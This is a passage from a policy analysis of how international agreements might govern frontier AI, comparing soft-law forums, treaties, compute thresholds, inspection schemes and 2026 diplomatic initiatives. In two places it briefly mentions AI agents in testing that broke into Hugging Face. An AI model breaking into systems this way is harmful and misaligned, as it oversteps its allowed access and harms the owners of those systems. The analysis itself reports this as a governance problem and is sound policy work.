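The FATF is the best test of whether forums merely record what the great powers want. The great powers had all backed the Security Council's 2001 order to criminalise terrorist financing, but Indonesia, Thailand and Turkey passed satisfactory laws only after a harsher FATF listing about a decade later. Since the great powers already agreed in 2001, their agreement cannot explain the timing. The listing probably explains it, although the list needed those same powers' support to have any effect.

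It is less clear why the list works. Morse credits market pressure, but Case-Ruchala and Nance reran the models behind that claim, and in later work found no link between listing and four measures of financial flows. They concluded that governments respond to a widespread belief that listing will hurt them. No such belief exists yet about an AI list, so its creators would have to establish one.

Forums may also change what great powers want. In a paper for the European Union Studies Association, Abraham Newman and Elliot Posner point out that American and European preferences on financial rules moved closer together before the 2008 crisis, a shift that theories based on power did not predict. They attribute this change partly to soft law.

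### Market size, networks and treaties

A large market gives a government little influence over other countries' rules if that government has no rules of its own. *Even Giants Need a Club* (Bach and Newman, 2005) argues that market power also depends on domestic institutions able to regulate. Privacy law supports this argument. The United States had a market comparable to Europe's but no general federal privacy law, so foreign governments that wanted a model or easier access to data had more reason to turn to the European Union.

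Professional networks seem to matter most after a law exists. Bach and Newman (2010), in *Transgovernmental Networks and Domestic Policy Convergence*, tracked insider-trading rules in 116 countries from 1977 to 2006. Countries with direct ties to powerful regulators were more likely to adopt the rules, and members of the international organisation of securities regulators were more likely to enforce them later. The enforcement finding is encouraging for soft forums, though regulators who already intend to enforce a rule may also be keener to join. Regular contact is not enough, since APEC's regulators have met for three decades and most still won't accept one another's tests.

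The best quantitative evidence for having a treaty in the background comes from environmental policy. Holzinger, Knill and Sommerer (2008), in *Environmental Policy Convergence*, compared 40 measures in 24 industrialised countries between 1970 and 2000. They scored how similar each pair of countries' policies were, from 0 (no similarity) to 1 (identical).

| Policies | Average similarity, 1970 | Average similarity, 2000 |
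|---|---|---|
| With a binding international requirement | 0.04 | 0.67 |
| Without one | 0.05 | 0.45 |

Binding requirements had the largest effect in their analysis, but countries also learned from one another when no international rule required it. Hungary, for instance, copied Germany's limits on heavy metals in industrial waste water. Contact through international bodies made countries more likely to have the same policies, but did not bring the limits those policies set closer together. The comparison in the table is imperfect, because the set of policies under binding rules grew over the period, and governments may make rules binding mainly where they already agree.

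Holzinger and colleagues found no sign that competition for business drove the convergence, and standards generally rose. This is some evidence that economic rivalry doesn't always weaken rules. But it may not apply to AI, because a developer might think that taking a safety precaution risks losing the entire industry to a competitor, which isn't a risk for a factory that installs a filter.

Putting an agreement in treaty form does not by itself make it stronger. In 2005, 148 countries adopted a UNESCO convention on cultural diversity over American opposition. Shaffer and Pollack call it soft law masquerading as a treaty, because it contains no real obligations. Its supporters wanted a text to cite against trade rules that favoured Hollywood.

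Great-power consent seems nearly essential where states give up a lot by holding back and rivals can exploit their restraint. In other cases, a large market, a network of regulators or a well-designed list can achieve a good deal without full agreement.

### Reasons to distrust the pattern

With only fifteen cases and six possible explanations, a pattern could easily appear by chance. The cases are also not independent, since the United States is important in nearly all of them. Anyone rating the cases also knows how they ended, and may assume that a rule was easy to comply with because it succeeded.

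Most of these forums are in the table because they are well known. Scholars may have overlooked others that helped officials solve a small problem, or that met for years and achieved nothing. Shaffer and Pollack suspect a similar bias in soft-law research, which draws heavily on cases where the United States and the EU already agreed.

The outcome evidence for most rows also consists only of a law, a certificate or a published document, because adoption is easy to count. If forums that get rules adopted often fail to change behaviour, the comparison makes them look better than they are. The pattern is good enough for rough predictions about AI, but not for assigning them probabilities.

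### Six kinds of AI commitment

Common terms and test methods for AI most resemble APEC's appliance standards. Everyone gains from measuring in the same way, so governments should keep agreeing on methods, as the testing institutes have begun to do, though governments will probably be much slower to accept one another's results. The main difference is that a television standard can remain useful for years, while a new AI model can make a test obsolete in months. Informal guidance is therefore likely to be more useful than a standard that a committee revises every five years.

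A shared form for incident reports should spread for the same reason, but getting companies to fill it in candidly will be harder. The closest precedent is the FATF's rule that banks report suspicious clients, which has force because a bank that stays silent can face a heavy fine. Under a voluntary scheme, companies would probably report incidents that outsiders had already noticed, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, and say less about failures inside their own systems. One advantage AI has over banking is that there are so few frontier developers that a regulator can question every one of them.

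Anyone can check whether a company has published a safety framework, just as anyone can check whether a country has published its Basel rules. Nearly all large developers that sell in Europe or California will probably publish one, whatever future summits agree on. But Basel's reviewers compare each country's rules with a common text, whereas each AI company decides what its own framework contains. Every company could eventually publish a framework even as the promises in them get weaker.

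For the security of model weights, the best comparison is the Common Criteria. Developers already want to keep thieves out, so they will do some of the work anyway, but they have less reason to guard against the harm a stolen model would do to others. Security should improve fastest if governments and banks refuse to buy from developers without an outside assessment. A certificate would have to cover the company's staff and data centres, not just one version of a product, and neither the company nor the assessor could publish all the details without helping attackers. Rivalry between the United States and China both helps and hinders, because each government wants its own companies' weights to be safe but may be glad to steal the other's.

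A promise to halt at a risk threshold resembles the Basel market risk rules, which each government delays while it waits for its main rival. The likely result is conditional promises that companies loosen when a competitor moves ahead, and three leading developers have already moved partway toward this. AI is the harder case in most respects. Other countries can read a bank capital rule, but only the developer may know that its unreleased model has crossed a threshold. A bank that waits a year can also catch up later, while a developer may fear that a year's delay would put it permanently behind. Having few developers should make a deal easier to negotiate, but it also allows one refusal to undo the deal, especially a refusal from the United States or China.

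The closest precedent for limits on military use of AI is the autonomous weapons talks, followed by the UN cyber norms. Both suggest that the major powers will accept a restatement of existing law and resist any ban that would change their plans. Smaller groups of willing states may go further, but their rivals will stay out. Monitoring would be harder than for older weapons. Inspectors can count stockpiled landmines, but an army can use the same model for logistics and for choosing targets, and change the model's instructions after the inspectors leave.

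## Which AI commitments need binding force

Three leading developers have loosened their promises to hold back a dangerous model. That is a reason to consider putting such promises into a treaty, but most of the treaties that researchers have evaluated failed to produce their intended effects.

### What research on treaties has found

Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, summarise a review they published with colleagues in 2022. The team collected 224 quantitative studies of treaties among more than two countries and pooled the 82 better ones. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security did not.

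For those other fields, the team compared four features negotiators can include. Only enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, seemed likely to improve results. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency showed no link to results. This fits the racing game, in which inspection deters cheating only if getting caught brings a penalty. Published reviews seem to work better for Basel and the FATF, but in those cases markets and foreign regulators impose much of the penalty.

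Two other findings favour soft forums. Treaties negotiated in smaller groups tended to do better, perhaps because large groups weaken the text to reach consensus. Studies also found larger effects when they measured from a treaty's signing than from its ratification or entry into force, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the effects came mainly from legal force.

None of this evidence is experimental. Governments may accept enforcement mainly where they already plan to comply, as Downs and colleagues would point out. The UN convention on children's rights had the worst results of any treaty, and the studies associated it with more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments signed it for the diplomatic credit and then faced few consequences for breaking it.

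A study of air pollution in Europe, *The relative effectiveness of overlapping international institutions*, comes closer to isolating the effect of enforcement. It compares a European Union directive with the UN's 1988 Sofia Protocol, which limits nitrogen oxides. The study uses difference-in-differences: if emissions fell by 20 percent in countries under an agreement and by 15 percent in similar countries outside it, the agreement's estimated effect would be the extra 5 points. The study attributes the Sofia Protocol's apparent reduction in emissions to the EU rules that many of the protocol's members also had to follow.

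The study calls the protocol "soft" because it manages compliance instead of punishing breaches, but the protocol is a legally binding treaty. The study therefore compares two binding instruments, only one of which had strong enforcement. It calls enforcement only a "likely" cause and finds that governments' enthusiasm for regulation also mattered.

*Soft Law, Hard Law, and Effective Implementation of International Environmental Norms* (Skjærseth, Stokke and Wettestad, 2006) examined agreements on the North Sea, air pollution and fishing subsidies. Governments reached ambitious norms more easily in soft forums, mainly because these were more flexible about who took part and which industries they covered. Unless negotiators had weakened the targets, binding agreements were more likely to change behaviour, because governments prepared them more thoroughly. But soft forums can set up intrusive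 inspections too.

Commitments with neither legal force nor incentives do not work well either. In 2010 the World Health Organization adopted a voluntary code on recruiting health workers from abroad. Four years later, *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* found that most informants in four rich countries knew of no significant policy change resulting from it.

Legal form seems to matter less than enforcement, but with AI the two are hard to separate because the party that has to comply is usually a company. National law can entitle an inspector to enter a data centre or a court to fine its owner, which a declaration by governments cannot do. The agreement between governments behind that law could still be soft, as it is for bank capital. A treaty becomes more useful when governments also want to inspect one another.

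### Breaches that pay, stay hidden and harm outsiders

A pledge is most likely to fail when breaking it is profitable, outsiders cannot easily see the breach, and the people harmed never dealt with the company. Companies have little reason to break a pledge when doing so isn't profitable. If everyone can see the breach, customers and rivals can respond. If it harms only customers, they can sue under their contracts or buy elsewhere. When all three conditions hold, none of these checks is reliable.

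| Commitment | Breach pays | Breach hard to see | Outsiders harmed | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use common test methods | No | No | Little | Voluntary guidance |
| Publish a safety framework | Slightly | No | Little | A publication law |
| Report internal incidents | Yes | Yes | Yes | A legal duty and protection for employees who speak up |
| Secure model weights | Somewhat | Yes | Yes | Outside inspection, perhaps as a condition of sale |
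| Halt at a risk threshold | Yes | Yes | Yes | A legal duty, inspectors and power to stop a model |
| Limit military use | Yes | Yes | Yes | The same, though armed forces are unlikely to admit inspectors |

### A binding duty to halt

A law that only repeated the Seoul promise to halt would let the developer choose the threshold and decide whether its model had reached it. The law has to assign both decisions to someone other than the developer.

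| | Seoul pledge | A binding version |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Do not develop or deploy if risks stay too high | Stop training, internal use and release until an inspector accepts the safeguards |
| Trigger | The company's own threshold | A large training run leads to tests, and a set test result leads to a halt |
| Inspector | None required | A public body with access to the model's weights |
| Evidence | What the company publishes | Raw test results, training records and interviews with staff |
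| Penalty | Bad publicity | Loss of permission to sell, and fines for concealment |

The trigger is the hardest part to write. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of the proposals and their technical limits, quotes Britain's AI Security Institute as saying that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. It also describes researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous skill probably lacks the skill, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, answering questions about viruses is much easier than helping a beginner make one.

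Righetti suggests designing tests whose results would convince a sceptical official. A test might compare 100 novices attempting a harmless laboratory procedure with the model's help and another 100 using ordinary internet access. The rule might require a halt if at least 20 more people succeed with the model. But such a trial could take months, and an impatient developer would object that the delay itself amounts to a halt.

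Someone also has to bear the burden of proof when a test result is unclear. Righetti assumes that governments will have to show that a model is dangerous. The researchers Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want developers to show that it is safe, as in other high-risk industries, though they concede that nobody can yet do this fully. A reasonable compromise would be to shift the burden to the developer once an early test raises serious concern. That will sometimes delay a harmless and useful model, so the developer needs the right to a quick appeal.

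Fines alone are a weak deterrent, and they cannot undo harm such as an epidemic. For a large developer of general-purpose models, the EU's AI Act caps fines at 3 percent of annual turnover, or about eleven days' sales. If regulators caught half of all breaches, the expected fine would be at most 1.5 percent of turnover. A developer would profit from breaking the rule whenever an early release was worth more than that.

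Requiring permission before release works better because outsiders can see that a company has released a model without a permit, but not that an unreleased model has crossed a threshold. Separate ballast tanks similarly made rule violations easier to see on oil tankers. Release permits would not reveal dangerous use inside the company, however. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing. To detect that kind of use, inspectors would need to know about large training runs as they happen.

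### What the proposed designs could verify now

Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty under which any model above a set amount of computing power would need rigorous oversight. Auditors would examine the model and the developer's security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The treaty is "conditional" because it restricts development only where those conditions are met.

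Compute is attractive as a first filter because it depends on physical chips from a concentrated supply chain. But the proposed thresholds differ enormously. The table below assumes that a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly the rate of Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip in training.

| Threshold (operations) | Who uses or proposes it | Chips needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | Miotti and Wasil | 1 chip for 29 days |
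| 10^23 | Tolga Bilge's draft treaty | 29 chips for 100 days |
| 10^24 | Robert Trager and colleagues | 290 chips for 100 days |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act; the campaign group PauseAI | 2,900 chips for 100 days |
| 10^26 | California and New York | 29,000 chips for 100 days |

Inspectors could plausibly find a site with 29,000 chips from its construction, power supply and purchase records, but no one could find every individual chip that runs for a month. A low threshold formally covers more of the dangerous models but is much harder to enforce. Newer chips make every threshold easier to reach, and better algorithms reduce the compute that a given ability requires. If that requirement halved every year, a model trained three years later with 10^25 operations would match one trained with 8 × 10^25 at the start.

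The institutes could begin some of this work now. They already test models that developers give them, and they could check a company's declared compute against its records. But they lack authority to pause anything, and their network does not include China. Scholefield and colleagues note that an institute may be able to examine weights closely only in its own jurisdiction, so the others would have to accept its results. Multinational inspection teams might help, if governments gave foreign inspectors access to their companies' most valuable secrets.

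Trager and colleagues propose certifying countries instead of models. An International AI Organisation would check whether each country's rules met international standards, and certified countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. Outside experts could do much of the checking today, since laws are public and assessors can interview regulators, as FATF assessors do. But a country with good laws might be certified even if its regulator misses a dangerous model. The trade penalty would also be least credible against the United States, because many certified countries would want to keep buying its models.

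Other proposals would base an AI agency on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). IAEA inspectors measure uranium and plutonium at declared sites and compare the amounts with each country's accounts. An AI agency could count chips at declared data centres, but it could not reliably tell from outside what the chips were computing, and its inventory would not show whether someone had copied or stolen a model. Even nuclear inspectors missed Iraq's secret weapons programme until after the 1991 Gulf War, because they had mainly checked sites Iraq had declared.

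Some drafts go further and allow only a joint international laboratory to build models above a second threshold. That would make inspectors' work simpler, because training a model above that threshold anywhere else would be a breach. It would also require the United States and China to hand over the work they are competing to lead.

### The Council of Europe's convention

An AI treaty already exists, but it addresses a different problem. The Council of Europe opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The convention requires governments to ensure that AI systems respect human rights and democratic processes throughout their use. Governments must apply its rules to public authorities and to companies working for them. They must also address risks from other private companies, but can choose different measures to do so.

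The convention does not cover national defence, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also generally exempts research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It might therefore not cover a dangerous model that is still in a laboratory. Governments must assess the need for a moratorium or ban on uses they consider incompatible with those values, but the convention does not require them to halt any. It sets no risk thresholds and gives inspectors no access to models.

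*What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey et al., 2026) reports that the European Union and 18 countries, including Britain, Canada and Japan, had signed the Council of Europe's AI convention by March 2026, but none had ratified it. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, to take effect. Like the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, it is binding but vague. Governments followed the Vienna Convention with the Montreal Protocol about two and a half years later, but the AI convention had not entered into force 18 months after it opened for signature.

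### What governments and developers wanted in late 2026

The leaders of Norway and Finland launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) at the United Nations on 21 September. The signatories ask for mandatory testing before release, independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks, and shared reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when models cross capability thresholds. Convening governments is a much weaker power than ordering a halt, and the text leaves open who would make the testing mandatory.

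Twenty countries had joined at the launch and 21 by the next day, along with the European Commission. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India among the countries that had not joined. Germany, Canada and Singapore signed, so the group has economic weight, but most frontier developers are based outside it.

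France promoted its own text, the Paris Call for AI Security. *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that governments, researchers and AI companies met in Paris on 9 November and pledged to test powerful models for dangerous capabilities and share warnings about serious incidents. Two weeks later, President Emmanuel Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris Call. He argued that companies should have to accept its principles to gain access to markets. A similar benefit attracted companies to the Data Privacy Framework, but Macron would need legislation to withhold market access.

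Macron was addressing a summit on AI safety that Barbados and the UN held in Bridgetown on 23 November. There UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on governments to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) lists common approaches to testing, basic transparency and independent oversight of advanced models among its proposed contents. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to hold governments to the timetable.

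Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that a buyer must be able to cut off a model in an emergency, and that this "has to be a condition of the sale". A small country could write this into its contracts without waiting for a treaty. Such a condition would not stop a model running elsewhere from attacking a Barbadian bank. If that happened, Mottley thought the developer should pay.

Britain wants the G20 to agree a Manchester Compact during its presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

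- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The second and third could become legal duties with fairly little redrafting, but the first requires something nobody yet knows how to guarantee. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the day before the announcement, the heads of Britain's AI Security Institute told the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that there were "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend.

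The institute is due to publish details of new standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), relaying a Politico analysis, says Britain's first task will be to win agreement on technical standards for advanced AI. The obstacles it lists are American reservations, Chinese ambitions, disagreements within the British government and a tight timetable. Technical standards are the part most likely to succeed. Britain has put off its AI bill until after an international agreement, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Waiting is risky because a British law would give inspectors powers that a compact could not, and other governments could copy the law.

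The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead. The first group's appeals make sense in the racing game, because a company that would lose by stopping alone could still gain if a law stopped everyone. But a leading company might also like rules that are expensive for smaller rivals to follow. Governments should judge a company's proposal by whether it would let inspectors constrain that company.

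The United States opposes the institutions the others are asking for. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that a White House official said the country would press G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies. The United States is willing to form smaller groups for other purposes. In November it signed a declaration on technology and supply-chain security with nine other participants in its Pax Silica initiative.

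*A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026), published in China's official Science and Technology Daily, attacked that declaration. China still favours the UN as the centre of AI governance, but that does not mean it would accept foreign inspectors in Chinese laboratories. It did not join the September appeal to explore an institution that could enable such inspections.

### Objections to binding rules

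Treaties are slow. *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health*, a study of the world's tobacco treaty, warns that negotiations can fail, cost a great deal and bring benefits only much later. Governments adopted the treaty's smuggling protocol in 2012, but it did not take effect until 2018. A frontier model can become outdated in months. Governments can shorten the delay by applying a treaty provisionally before they ratify it, as they did with the GATT for almost half a century, or by passing national laws first. Neither helps if they cannot agree on a text, so slowness remains a serious objection to treaties for anyone who expects the greatest danger within two or three years.

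A treaty could also fix the wrong rule, which is a good reason to keep compute figures and test scores out of the main text. Miotti and Wasil would have governments review the threshold at least once a year, and other researchers suggest every couple of months. The Montreal Protocol lets a two-thirds majority tighten limits on chemicals it already covers, and the change binds every party. An AI treaty could fix the duty to halt and leave the numbers to a technical body with a similar voting rule. But the United States and China would be reluctant to let others outvote them on their most important industry, and might insist on a veto.

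The third objection is that the countries that matter most will stay out. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* describes the same danger in the trade in made-to-order DNA, where a supplier in an unregulated country can become a safe haven. It argues for binding rules for everyone but says governments are unlikely to agree on them now.

A few countries could start without the rest. The signatories of the September appeal could jointly require testing before a company sells a frontier model to their citizens. If they kept to this requirement, American and Chinese developers would have to choose between testing and losing those customers. The requirement would not cover models that a developer uses only at home, and the signatories might drop it if their own businesses fell behind without the newest model.

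For a halt, the smallest useful group is probably the United States and China. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles had only two original parties. Together they destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles by 1991, and each stationed inspectors at one of the other's missile sites. Missiles are easier to count than training runs, and in 2019 the United States left the treaty, accusing Russia of cheating. Still, two rivals that distrust each other may accept mutual inspections more readily than the judgement of a body with 190 members.

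The Chernobyl nuclear accident of April 1986 partly supports the view that governments will act only after a disaster. By September, governments had adopted a treaty requiring countries to report nuclear accidents that could affect their neighbours, and it took effect in October. But reporting an accident is a fairly light obligation. The treaty on the safety of the reactors themselves followed only in 1994, and it relies on peer review, with no penalties. A serious AI accident might likewise produce a duty to report within months but no duty to halt, unless governments had already worked out what would trigger a halt and how it would be inspected.
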